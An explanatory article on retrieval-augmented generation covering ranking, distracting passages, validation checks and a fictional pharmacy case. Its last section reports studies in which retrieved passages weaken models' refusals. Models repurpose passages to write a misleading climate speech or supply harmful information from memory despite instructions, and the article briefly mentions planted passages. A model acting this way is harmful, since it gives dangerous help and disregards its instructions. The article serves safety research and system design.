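# Retrieval-augmented generation without safety checks: irrelevant and dangerous passages, and how to validate what is retrieved

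## How a plain retrieval pipeline works and which checks it lacks

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds pieces of text in a document collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by combining a retriever with a generator. The retriever ranks stored text against the question and returns the highest-ranked pieces, and the generator is the language model that writes the answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) give two reasons for adding search to a language model. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, contain no private documents, and retraining the model to keep up with recent events costs too much. A RAG system avoids both problems, and its owner can correct it by replacing a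 document.

A plain retrieval pipeline passes whatever the search returns to the generator, which bases its answer on that text without any check in between. Post-retrieval validation is the general term for checks added between these two steps.

### From documents to passages

Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, divide the pipeline into indexing, which runs in advance, and answering, which runs for every question. Indexing starts by cutting each document into passages, the units that the system stores and retrieves. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares sizes from 80 to 140 tokens (words or fragments of words), and LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, a troubleshooting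 page for a RAG toolkit, suggests trying 1,024 tokens or more. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that neighbouring passages share a little text, so that a cut does not separate a sentence from its context, but Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, saw no advantage in overlap.

Splitting a document into passages can cut an answer in two, so that no passage contains all of it and no search can retrieve it whole. Splitting can also remove what Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, call discourse context, meaning the period in which a statement held and the conditions attached to it. For example, a guideline may be marked "withdrawn" on its cover but not near the dosing table on page four. Once that table is a separate passage, nothing in its text shows that the guideline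 has lapsed. Karpukhin and colleagues preserve some of the context by putting the source article's title at the start of every passage. *Agentic Large Language Models* goes further and advises storing headings, timestamps and authorship with the text as metadata. If this metadata isn't stored during indexing, a later check on dates or sources will have no data to use.

### Vectors, cosine similarity and keywords

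An encoder, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 384 entries in *A Systems-Level Analysis* and 768 in the work of Karpukhin and colleagues. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and the retriever looks for the passages whose vectors point most nearly the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question vector *q* and the passage vector *p*:

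$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). Suppose vectors had only two entries and the question's vector was (3, 4). A passage at (4, 3) scores (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A passage at (12, 5) scores (36 + 20) / (5×13) = 56/65, or about 0.86. A passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Vector length doesn't affect the score, so a passage at (8, 6) would also score 0.96. Karpukhin and colleagues rank by the numerator alone, the dot product, which equals the cosine when every vector has length 1.

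Vectors can match meaning where the words differ. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of asking who the "bad guy" is in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage about "the villain Sauron" answers without using the phrase. Keyword search would struggle with that question because its standard scoring function, BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) derive in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, adds up a weight for each question word that occurs in the document. But keyword search is strong on exact strings such as product codes and numbers, so *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends storing both kinds of index and searching them together.

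The retriever sorts the passages by score and returns the top *k*, where *k* is a fixed number. Software then pastes these into a prompt with the question. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) write prompting and generation together as *r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)*, where the generator *G* produces a response *r* from an instruction *i*, the retrieved documents *D_k* and the question *q*, joined by a template. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), *k* is 5 and the instruction is "Based on the following context, answer the question." That wording presupposes that the context contains an answer. An and colleagues use a stricter instruction, telling the model to use only the supplied documents, but they don't specify what it should do when those documents don't help. A builder can tell the model to reply "unanswerable" in that case, but Chen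 and colleagues found that generators often answer anyway.

### Why the search does not come back empty

Karpukhin and colleagues define a retriever as a function that takes a question and a collection and returns a subset of exactly *k* texts, so it cannot return an empty result. According to Google Cloud's documentation, users of its AlloyDB database likewise specify how many rows a similarity search should return. pgEdge's *Querying*, a manual page on vector search in the PostgreSQL database, gives two commands. One ends in `ORDER BY embedding <-> '[3,1,2]' LIMIT 5`, which sorts the table by distance from the vector [3,1,2] and returns the nearest five rows, however far away they are. The other contains `WHERE embedding <-> '[3,1,2]' < 5`, which returns only rows within a distance of 5, and there may be none. Plain RAG uses the sorting command. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a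 web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page.

In the two-dimensional example, deleting the passage at (4, 3) moves the passage at (12, 5) into first place, though its score is still 0.86. Deleting that passage too makes the one at (4, −3) the best match in the collection, even though its similarity is zero.

Training reinforces this relative character. For each question, Karpukhin and colleagues train their encoders on one relevant passage with score *s⁺* and several irrelevant ones with scores *s⁻*, and minimise

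$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum e^{s^-}}$$

Adding the same constant *c* to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by *eᶜ* and leaves *L* unchanged. Training therefore rewards a gap between the relevant passage's score and the others, regardless of the overall level of the scores. BM25 is also built for ranking. Robertson and Zaragoza start from the probability that a document is relevant, then drop terms that do not affect the order of the documents, and they warn that the result is hard to convert back into a probability. Scores can still help spot a failed search, but the cut-off has to come from somewhere other than the ranking. LlamaIndex lists a relevance threshold among the things a builder adds.

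Keyword search can return nothing when none of the question's words appear in the collection, because a BM25 index need not score documents that share no words with the question. This will hardly ever happen when someone searches a pharmacy's files with a question about medicines.

Karpukhin and colleagues tested a vector retriever on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, using Wikipedia as the source. Its top 20 passages included an answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. For the other 21.6%, it still returned twenty passages, none of which contained an answer. Such passages rarely look unrelated to the question. *Are We There Yet?* (2022) reports that, for a strong vector retriever, the top passage shared no words with the question in only 0.01% of queries and just one word in 2.64%. Dai and colleagues describe the typical error as a near miss, a passage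 that is close to the question in vector space but does not answer it.

### Four questions to put to the retrieved passages

Whether a retrieved passage is good is too vague to implement as a single test. It breaks into four questions, and a passage can pass on one and fail on another.

**Is the passage relevant?** A relevant passage contains information needed to answer the question. Chen and colleagues use the question "When was Parasite's director born?" A passage stating that Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite* is relevant because answering requires knowing who the director is. A passage about an award the film won in 2019 shares the topic but doesn't help answer the question.

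**Is the set sufficient?** The passage naming Bong is relevant but not sufficient, because it gives no birth year. Adding a passage with Bong's birth year completes the set. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) stress in *SURE-RAG* that sufficiency is a property of the whole set, since scoring a single passage can't reveal that another is missing. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the usual definition in *Sufficient Context*, which is that a question has sufficient context if a plausible answer exists given the information in the passages. In this sense, any year would be a plausible answer for a birth year.

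**Is the content true?** If the passage about Bong's birth contained a misprint, the set would still be sufficient. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately so that the test can be used in a running system, where there are no known correct answers to compare against. Truth is the hardest of the four to check because it can't be determined from the question and the passage alone. In practice, builders instead check who issued the text, whether it is still in force, and whether independent sources agree with it.

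**Is it safe to act on in this case?** A parent asks for the paracetamol dose for a three-year-old but doesn't mention that the child had a cold remedy containing paracetamol this morning. The system retrieves a current leaflet with the correct dose for that age. The leaflet is relevant, accurate and sufficient to answer the question as typed, but following it could give this child too much. To catch the danger, the system needs facts about the person asking that no passage contains. An and colleagues also found that harmless documents led models to unsafe answers, so a clean collection doesn't guarantee a safe reply.

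### The pharmacy example

The following case is fictional and contains no real doses. A pharmacy runs a RAG assistant for its customers, with *k* set to 5. A parent asks it how much paracetamol to give a small child. Nobody has added the current children's paracetamol leaflet to the collection, and the retriever returns these five passages:

| Passage | What it shares with the question | What is wrong with it |
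|---|---|---|
| A. Adult paracetamol leaflet | The drug, and a dose | The dose is for adults |
| B. Children's ibuprofen leaflet | The age group, and a dose | It concerns another drug |
| C. Withdrawn children's paracetamol guidance | The drug, the age group and a dose | It is no longer in force |
| D. Unsigned upload on children's paracetamol | The drug, the age group and a dose | The dose is wrong, and no one vouches for it |
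| E. Paracetamol storage instructions | The drug | It contains no dose |

Passage C has a real precedent. In 2011 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, replaced its dosing recommendations for children's liquid paracetamol, and Drug Safety Update's *Paracetamol* (2011) reminded health professionals of the change as relabelled products reached the market. Nursery World's *Revised guidelines for paracetamol use for children under six* explains that the former guidance set one dose for all children from one to six, so younger ones may have received more than they needed. If the old text had remained in a collection, it would still have closely matched a parent's question about dosing.

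A plain pipeline puts all five passages into the prompt. C and D are the most likely to supply the answer, because they match the question on every point that a retriever measures. Changing their rank would not help, because the five passages lack the evidence needed to give a correct dose. The right outcome is a refusal that states missing evidence as the reason.

### The order of the checks

C and D also show why the order of the checks matters. Joren and colleagues count contradictory passages as insufficient context, and C and D give different doses, so a sufficiency check could fail the original five passages for a reason that has little to do with the danger. If a date check removes C, the contradiction disappears and the set becomes sufficient, with D as the only source of a children's paracetamol dose. Removing one bad passage makes the other more persuasive, so a sufficiency check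 is useful only after every check that removes passages has run.

Cost matters as well. Scores already exist when the search ends, while judging a passage against the question takes further computation. A working order is:

1. **Retrieval scores.** Look for signs that the whole search has failed, before spending anything on single passages.
2. **Passage relevance.** Compare each passage with the question and drop those that only share its topic.
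3. **Domain rules.** Apply domain checks, which come from the rules of the field: whether guidance is in force, whether it covers this patient, and who issued it.
4. **Planted content.** Look for planted passages, which someone put into the collection in order to change the system's answers. D might be one, or it might be an honest mistake; the parent is at risk either way.
5. **Sufficiency.** Read the surviving passages together and decide whether they support an answer.
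6. **Answer or refuse.** Pass the surviving passages to the generator, or decline and, in the pharmacy's case, send the parent to the pharmacist.

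## What irrelevant passages do to answers

A generator that receives five useless passages could ignore them all, but whether it does depends largely on the passages. In the pharmacy example, the storage instructions (passage E) contain no dose, so a model is unlikely to mistake anything in them for an answer. The adult leaflet (passage A) is also irrelevant, but it contains a dose that a model could easily report as the child's. Researchers have found a way to measure this difference in risk.

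### Measuring the distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model one question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. Since the passage never contains it, NO-RESPONSE is always the right reply. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that the model replies with anything else:

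$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

If the probability of NO-RESPONSE is 0.3, the distracting effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An effect near 0 means the model almost always declines, and an effect near 1 means it almost always answers from a passage that cannot support an answer. The calculation takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so Amiraz and colleagues read off the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE".

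The distracting effect score works best for comparing passages on the same question, because a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which raises the score for every passage alike. The score also measures distraction only if the passage is already known to be irrelevant, since a passage with the correct answer makes NO-RESPONSE unlikely too. Amiraz and colleagues use the known answers in public question sets to exclude passages that contain or imply the answer. A running system has no such answers, so the score is useful for research and testing but not as a live filter.

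Across seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation between any two models' distraction scores was between 0.47 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that both models put the passages in the same order. A passage that distracts one model therefore tends to distract the others, so swapping one of these models for another would not remove the problem.

### Four kinds of distracting passage

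A small collection may hold few distracting passages for a given question, so Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write some. They asked for four kinds:

| Kind | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses something close to the question but omits the answer | For Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, it gives his son Robert's |
| Hypothetical | Describes a situation in which the answer would differ | For the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, it describes week-long hunting trips in ancient Rome |
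| Negation | States a wrong answer in order to deny it | It calls the idea that students pay no tax on earnings a misconception |
| Modal statement | Offers a wrong answer as uncertain | It suggests that the Egyptians may have built the Pyramids with an encircling embankment |

One test question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage gives the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage, written as a modal statement, says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, the model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the second passage explicitly says this is wrong. When the second passage instead named the films in which two other Willie Nelson songs appear, the model answered correctly.

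That contrast fits the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, where modal statements were the most distracting of the four written kinds and related-topic passages the least. A passage seems to distract more when it attaches a candidate answer to the exact thing the question asks about than when it only shares the topic. By that reasoning, the pharmacy's two passages on children's paracetamol (C and D) are more dangerous than the ibuprofen leaflet (B).

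### Why better search returns more distracting passages

Ordinary retrieval produced stronger distractors than Claude did. Amiraz and colleagues compared eight sources of irrelevant passages. The most distracting source was a vector retriever followed by a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each passage and re-sorts the results. This combination supplied the most distracting passage for Llama-3.1-8B, or tied for it, on 52% of questions.

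One of its passages concerned when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005, but the retrieved passage gives 29 September 2007, when the channel began showing episodes dubbed by a different company. The passage's distracting effect was 1.0 for all seven models, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 2007 even when the prompt also included the correct passage.

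The average effect of an irrelevant passage fell from rank 1 to rank 20 with every retrieval method, probably because the retriever and the generator respond to the same features. An irrelevant passage ranks first only if it looks like an answer. It names the right subject, shares the question's vocabulary and includes a date when the question asks for one. These features also make the generator likely to use it.

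A reranker applies a stricter version of the same test. It pushes down passages that only roughly resemble an answer, so any irrelevant passage still near the top has passed both tests. Adding the reranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages among the top five results. A reranker also lifts relevant passages and may improve the answers overall. But when the collection holds no answer, as in the pharmacy, better ranking puts the most convincing wrong passages at the top.

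### When the right passage is also there

Retrieving the right passage does not cancel the harm. Amiraz and colleagues called a passage weakly distracting if its effect was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. They then placed one such passage beside the correct one, tried both orders, and averaged the accuracy on Natural Questions:

| Model | Right passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Points lost to the hard one |
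|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

The larger models in each family lost less, but even the 70-billion-parameter model lost almost six points to a single passage.

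Real prompts usually contain more than two passages. Dai and colleagues tested an older model, LLaMA-2-7B, on 500 questions. It answered 23.6% correctly without retrieval and 43.2% when given only one right passage. Adding nine irrelevant passages lowered accuracy to at most 26.6%, wherever the right passage was placed, which removed nearly all the benefit of retrieving it. With only irrelevant passages, accuracy was 8.0%, about a third of the accuracy without retrieval.

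Nine extra passages also make the prompt longer, and length alone might confuse a model. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) held length constant to isolate the effect of the passages' content. Every prompt had twenty 50-word passages, one of which contained the answer. In the first version, the other nineteen were the top-ranked wrong passages from a keyword search. In the second, fifteen of the nineteen came from far down the ranking.

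The small model Phi-2 gave the exact answer to 52.5% of questions with the right passage alone, 24.5% with nineteen close competitors added, and 30.5% after the swap. The swap recovered 6 of the 28 points lost, which shows that competition itself does harm. The remaining loss could come from length or from the four close competitors still in the prompt. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 4.5 points in exact answers, which could have been chance, though its replies contained the right answer somewhere 9 points more often. With 80-word passages, its gain in exact answers disappeared. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer passages keep more of the surrounding text that identifies the right passage.

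### Random passages are usually less harmful

Cuconasu and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Amiraz and colleagues, found that related but irrelevant passages lowered answer quality, while random passages did not. This is consistent with the idea that a passage's resemblance to the question causes most of the damage.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, repeated the comparison with models that reason at length before answering. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% with clean input, 81% with a random document added and 33% with a misleading related one. On MuSiQue, a similar set, it scored 87.3%, 85.0% and 37.4% under the same three conditions. The related documents were a harder test than ordinary search results, because a language model wrote them for each question. Even so, on a third set, SealQA, they lowered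 Gemini's score by less than two points.

Random documents do less harm than related ones on the whole, but the reverse was true for DeepSeek-R1 on MultihopRAG. Its score fell from 70% to 41% with a random document and to 63.3% with a related one.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, examined how a sentence with no bearing on a question can interfere at all. They gave small open models the text "The capital of Germany is" and measured the logit of "Berlin", the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Putting different text in front changed the logit as follows:

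| Text placed in front | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| A statement that Berlin is the capital | +4.8 |
| A statement that Paris is the capital of France | +1.8 |
| The single word "Calculator" | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful" | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |
| A statement that Munich is the capital of Germany | −2.6 |

If the logits of all other words stayed the same, a drop of 1.1 in the logit of "Berlin" would cut its odds against any one of them to about a third (*e*⁻¹·¹) of their previous value. The sentence about France helps because it shows the pattern the answer should follow.

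Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the interference to about ten attention heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When an unrelated sentence is present, these heads shift some of their attention from the question to that sentence. The right answer then loses support mainly because less information arrives from the question, rather than because the added sentence counts against it. Blocking these heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the largest models.

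### Following the evidence in medical answers

The experiments so far mostly use trivia questions with short answers. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested a plain pipeline on medical questions, where a wrong or missing fact can injure someone. Of the 200 questions, 100 came from real patients and 100 were in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. The retriever searched medical literature, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and the pipeline passed the top 16 passages straight to the generator.

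The study rests on a list of 1,924 required facts, each essential to an adequate answer to one of the questions. Eighteen medical experts, half of them students and half residents or clinical fellows, made 80,482 judgments in four groups:

- **Retrieval:** whether each of the 16 passages supported each required fact for its question (1,924 × 16 = 30,784 judgments).
- **Citation:** which retrieved passage, if any, each cited reference came from (26,032).
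- **Factuality:** whether each statement in an answer was correct (15,970).
- **Completeness:** whether each of the four answers to a question included each required fact (1,924 × 4 = 7,696).

A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one required fact, even partly. On average, only 21.8% of the sixteen passages retrieved for each question were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. The passages for a question covered an average of 40.7% of its required facts (53.6% for patients' questions and 27.8% for examination questions). Retrieving more passages raised coverage slowly, while the share of irrelevant ones grew.

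Adding these passages made the answers slightly worse. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as factual only if every statement in it was correct. By that measure, GPT-4o fell from 68.0% (136 answers) without retrieval to 62.0% (124) with it, though its share of correct statements fell by only 1.6 points. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The experts did not know which answers had used retrieval.

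Kim and colleagues traced errors by linking each statement to the passage it cited. GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when they cited an irrelevant one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used 400 mg but had not examined which dose was safe. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

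For omissions, they sorted the required facts by what had happened to the supporting evidence. They then compared how completely each model covered the same facts without and with retrieval, giving half credit for partial coverage:

| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
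| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the evidence and the models cited it. When the search missed the evidence, the models left out facts they had included when answering from memory. An incomplete set of passages can therefore keep a model from using knowledge it already has.

These links between evidence and errors are associations and may not be causal, since a hard question may lead to both a poor search and a poor answer. An answer that cites a passage is also more likely to mention the fact in it, which favours the first row of the table. A citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. The factuality ratings were also uncertain, because the experts agreed only moderately (0.512 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The comparison of answers with and without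 retrieval is more reliable, because the same models answered the same questions both times. Kim and colleagues later used the relevance judgments to train a filter for irrelevant passages.

### Whether newer models are still distracted

Some results suggest that reasoning before answering keeps irrelevant passages from lowering accuracy. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, two necessary and 16 distractors. In the mode where it reasons at length first, Qwen3-8B was as accurate with all 18 documents as with the two necessary ones alone.

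Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They used 144 questions whose answers change over time, such as who currently holds a record. Web search helped all thirteen models in their main comparison and raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1%. For the remaining failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they first gave the model only the documents with the right evidence. If it then answered correctly, they put the other search results back, and if it failed again, they attributed the failure to distraction.

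Among the reviewed failures, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini's involved an error after retrieval. Poor searches were involved in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini's (one failure can involve both). Most of the errors after retrieval came from distraction.

In a controlled version of the test, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the right evidence and 64.6% when Hu and colleagues added outdated pages. It scored 55.6% when they mixed in current pages that answered a slightly different question, for example about the United States instead of the world. With so few questions, the size of the further drop from 64.6% to 55.6% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 16.7 points. Choosing the newest page guards against outdated ones, but it fails when the newest page answers the wrong question. Zhang and colleagues may have found so little distraction because their distractors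 did not come from a web full of competing versions of the same fact.

A strong model can do worse with search than without it. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's accuracy was 48.6% from memory, 36.1% when it searched with DuckDuckGo, and 41.0% with Tavily. In medicine, Kim and colleagues found that plain retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on five sets of exam-style questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. Plain retrieval raised the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 2.1 points on the exam questions, and by 8.2 points in naming the right diagnosis first in dermatology records.

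Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned most of what common medical sources contain, so passages from them add little and can still mislead it. A passage must therefore meet a higher standard to be worth giving to a stronger model. The exceptions are facts that no model could have learned in training, such as a hospital's own protocols or a newly revised dose. Kim and colleagues point out that benchmarks like theirs rarely test these. The pharmacy's missing leaflet could contain such facts.

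## How retrieval changes a model's response to harmful requests

A model should refuse some requests no matter how good the evidence is. A pharmacy's assistant, for example, should not help someone plan an overdose, even if its collection contains every fact needed. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, but mostly on questions without retrieved passages in the prompt. An and colleagues tested eleven models and found that this training worked less well in eight of them when passages accompanied the question, even with a collection no more dangerous than an encyclopedia.

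### Harmful questions with Wikipedia passages

An and colleagues took 5,592 harmful questions from public test sets, covering 16 risk categories such as malware, fraud and misinformation. They assumed a system should refuse every question. Each model answered first without retrieved text, then with the five Wikipedia passages that best matched the question in a keyword search. The researchers classified the answers as safe or unsafe using Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained for this task.

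Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions from memory and to 9.2% with passages. Its unsafe answers from memory fell into 7 of the 16 categories, and with passages they fell into all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely moved. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models:

| Model | No passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages | All questions with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
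| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |

A set of five passages counted as unsafe if at least one of them contained a harmful answer to the question. That was true of 5.3% of the sets, and the other 94.7% were safe. The last column combines the two before it in those proportions. For Llama-3-8B:

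$$0.947\times 7.9\%+0.053\times 31.5\%\approx 7.5\%+1.7\%=9.2\%$$

Out of 1,000 harmful questions, retrieval would return safe passages for about 947, and the model would give unsafe answers to 75 of those. Retrieval would return unsafe passages for the other 53, and the model would give unsafe answers to 17. An unsafe answer is about four times as likely after an unsafe set of passages, but safe sets are so much more common that about 82% of the unsafe answers would follow passages with no harmful answer in them. A perfect filter that replaced every unsafe set with a safe one would only lower the share of unsafe answers from 9.2% to 7.9%.

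Gemma-7B seems to be an exception because passages made it slightly safer, but some of its apparent safety comes from misreading them. When An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions with passages that contained the answers, Gemma refused 22.2% of them, often because it wrongly concluded that the passages had nothing relevant. Llama-3-8B refused 1.1%. A low rate of unsafe answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the model answers harmless questions.

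### Two observed behaviours and a conjecture

An and colleagues read a sample of cases to see how safe passages could lead to unsafe answers, and found two behaviours. In the first, the model repurposed the passages. For example, without passages, Llama-3-8B refused to write a politician's speech misleading the public about climate change. When given passages that partly explained why people deny climate change and how to counter this, it wrote the speech and may have reused some of those reasons as arguments.

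In the second, the model added material from memory despite an instruction to use only the passages. Many of the points in the speech had no source in the passages.

An and colleagues offer two explanations for these behaviours but tested neither. They suspect that relevant passages make a topic look free of safety concerns, and that a prompt asking for a synthesis of sources differs so much from the prompts used in safety training that the model prioritises being helpful. Another of their results rules out a simpler explanation, that Llama-3-8B always ignores the instruction to use only the passages. When they paired harmless questions with random passages, the model gave the correct answer from memory only 0.3% of the time.

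In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested models that could search Wikipedia or the web for themselves. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval and 68% with a Wikipedia search. Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering raised refusals to 84%. In a test with Llama-3.2-3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety, and safety was no worse with a search that found the right documents three times as often.

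Yu and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens refusals, perhaps because the model treats its task as summarising information. But they always searched for text about the request. A test with unrelated documents is needed to tell whether the effect depends on the text's topic.

### Four conditions that separate the topic from the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran that test. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere on Wikipedia and put each one to five open models under four conditions:

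- **No documents:** the model answers from memory.
- **Harmful answer present:** the model receives a document that contains at least part of the answer.
- **On-topic:** the documents concern the same subject but do not contain the answer.
- **Random:** the documents concern harmless, unrelated subjects such as bird migration or gardens.

They supplied the documents directly, so a poor search could not make a model look safe by missing the harmful one. The table shows how often each model's reply conveyed the harmful information, as a percentage of the 346 questions:

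| Model | No documents | Harmful answer present | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges rate each reply for harm, and counted a reply as unsafe if at least two rated it harmful. These ratings were lower overall but followed a similar pattern. All five models were most harmful when a document contained the answer and safest with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi was slightly more harmful, though its rate stayed low, and Qwen was clearly more harmful.

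The low figures for random documents are less reassuring than they look, because a model can refuse when its documents lack the answer as well as when a request is harmful. Refusals for lack of an answer became more common as the documents moved further from the topic, and they end once the search finds a document with the answer. Gemma conveyed the harmful information for 2.0% of questions when given random documents and 74.9% when given the document with the answer.

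*RAG-Safety-Bench* confirms the earlier findings that documents containing a harmful answer are far more dangerous than others, and that documents without one can still make some models less safe. In one case with on-topic documents, Qwen said that they did not contain the requested information, then supplied it from memory. When given random documents instead, it said only that the information was missing.

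*RAG-Safety-Bench* also corrects the earlier work. The harm from on-topic documents depends on the model, so it is not a general property of retrieval. Random documents made every model safer, so the mere presence of retrieved text does not explain the harm. The paper also weakens the advice from An and colleagues that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. That held for Phi, but Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe with documents that were on-topic or contained the answer.

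The two studies disagree most about the Llama models. Safe passages raised Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers from 0.3% to 7.9%, while on-topic documents had no such effect on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The questions may explain part of the gap. An and colleagues included writing requests, such as the climate speech, that any plausible text would satisfy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked for particular information missing from the on-topic documents. Questions with one specific answer give a model less chance to repurpose a document.

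A third experiment supports the idea that the effect varies by model. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and scored replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They rated each page by how far it opposed or helped with the request. The average score of eight open models was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an off-topic page, 2.25 with a page that opposed the request, and 2.91 with one that helped. A page full of warnings on the same subject as the request can therefore make a harmful answer more likely.

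*RAG-Safety-Bench* also tested three of the eight models, and the results match. Opposing pages raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 0.93 points, while Gemma-3-12B's fell by 0.05 and Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 0.17, which could have been chance. Among the commercial models, scores rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

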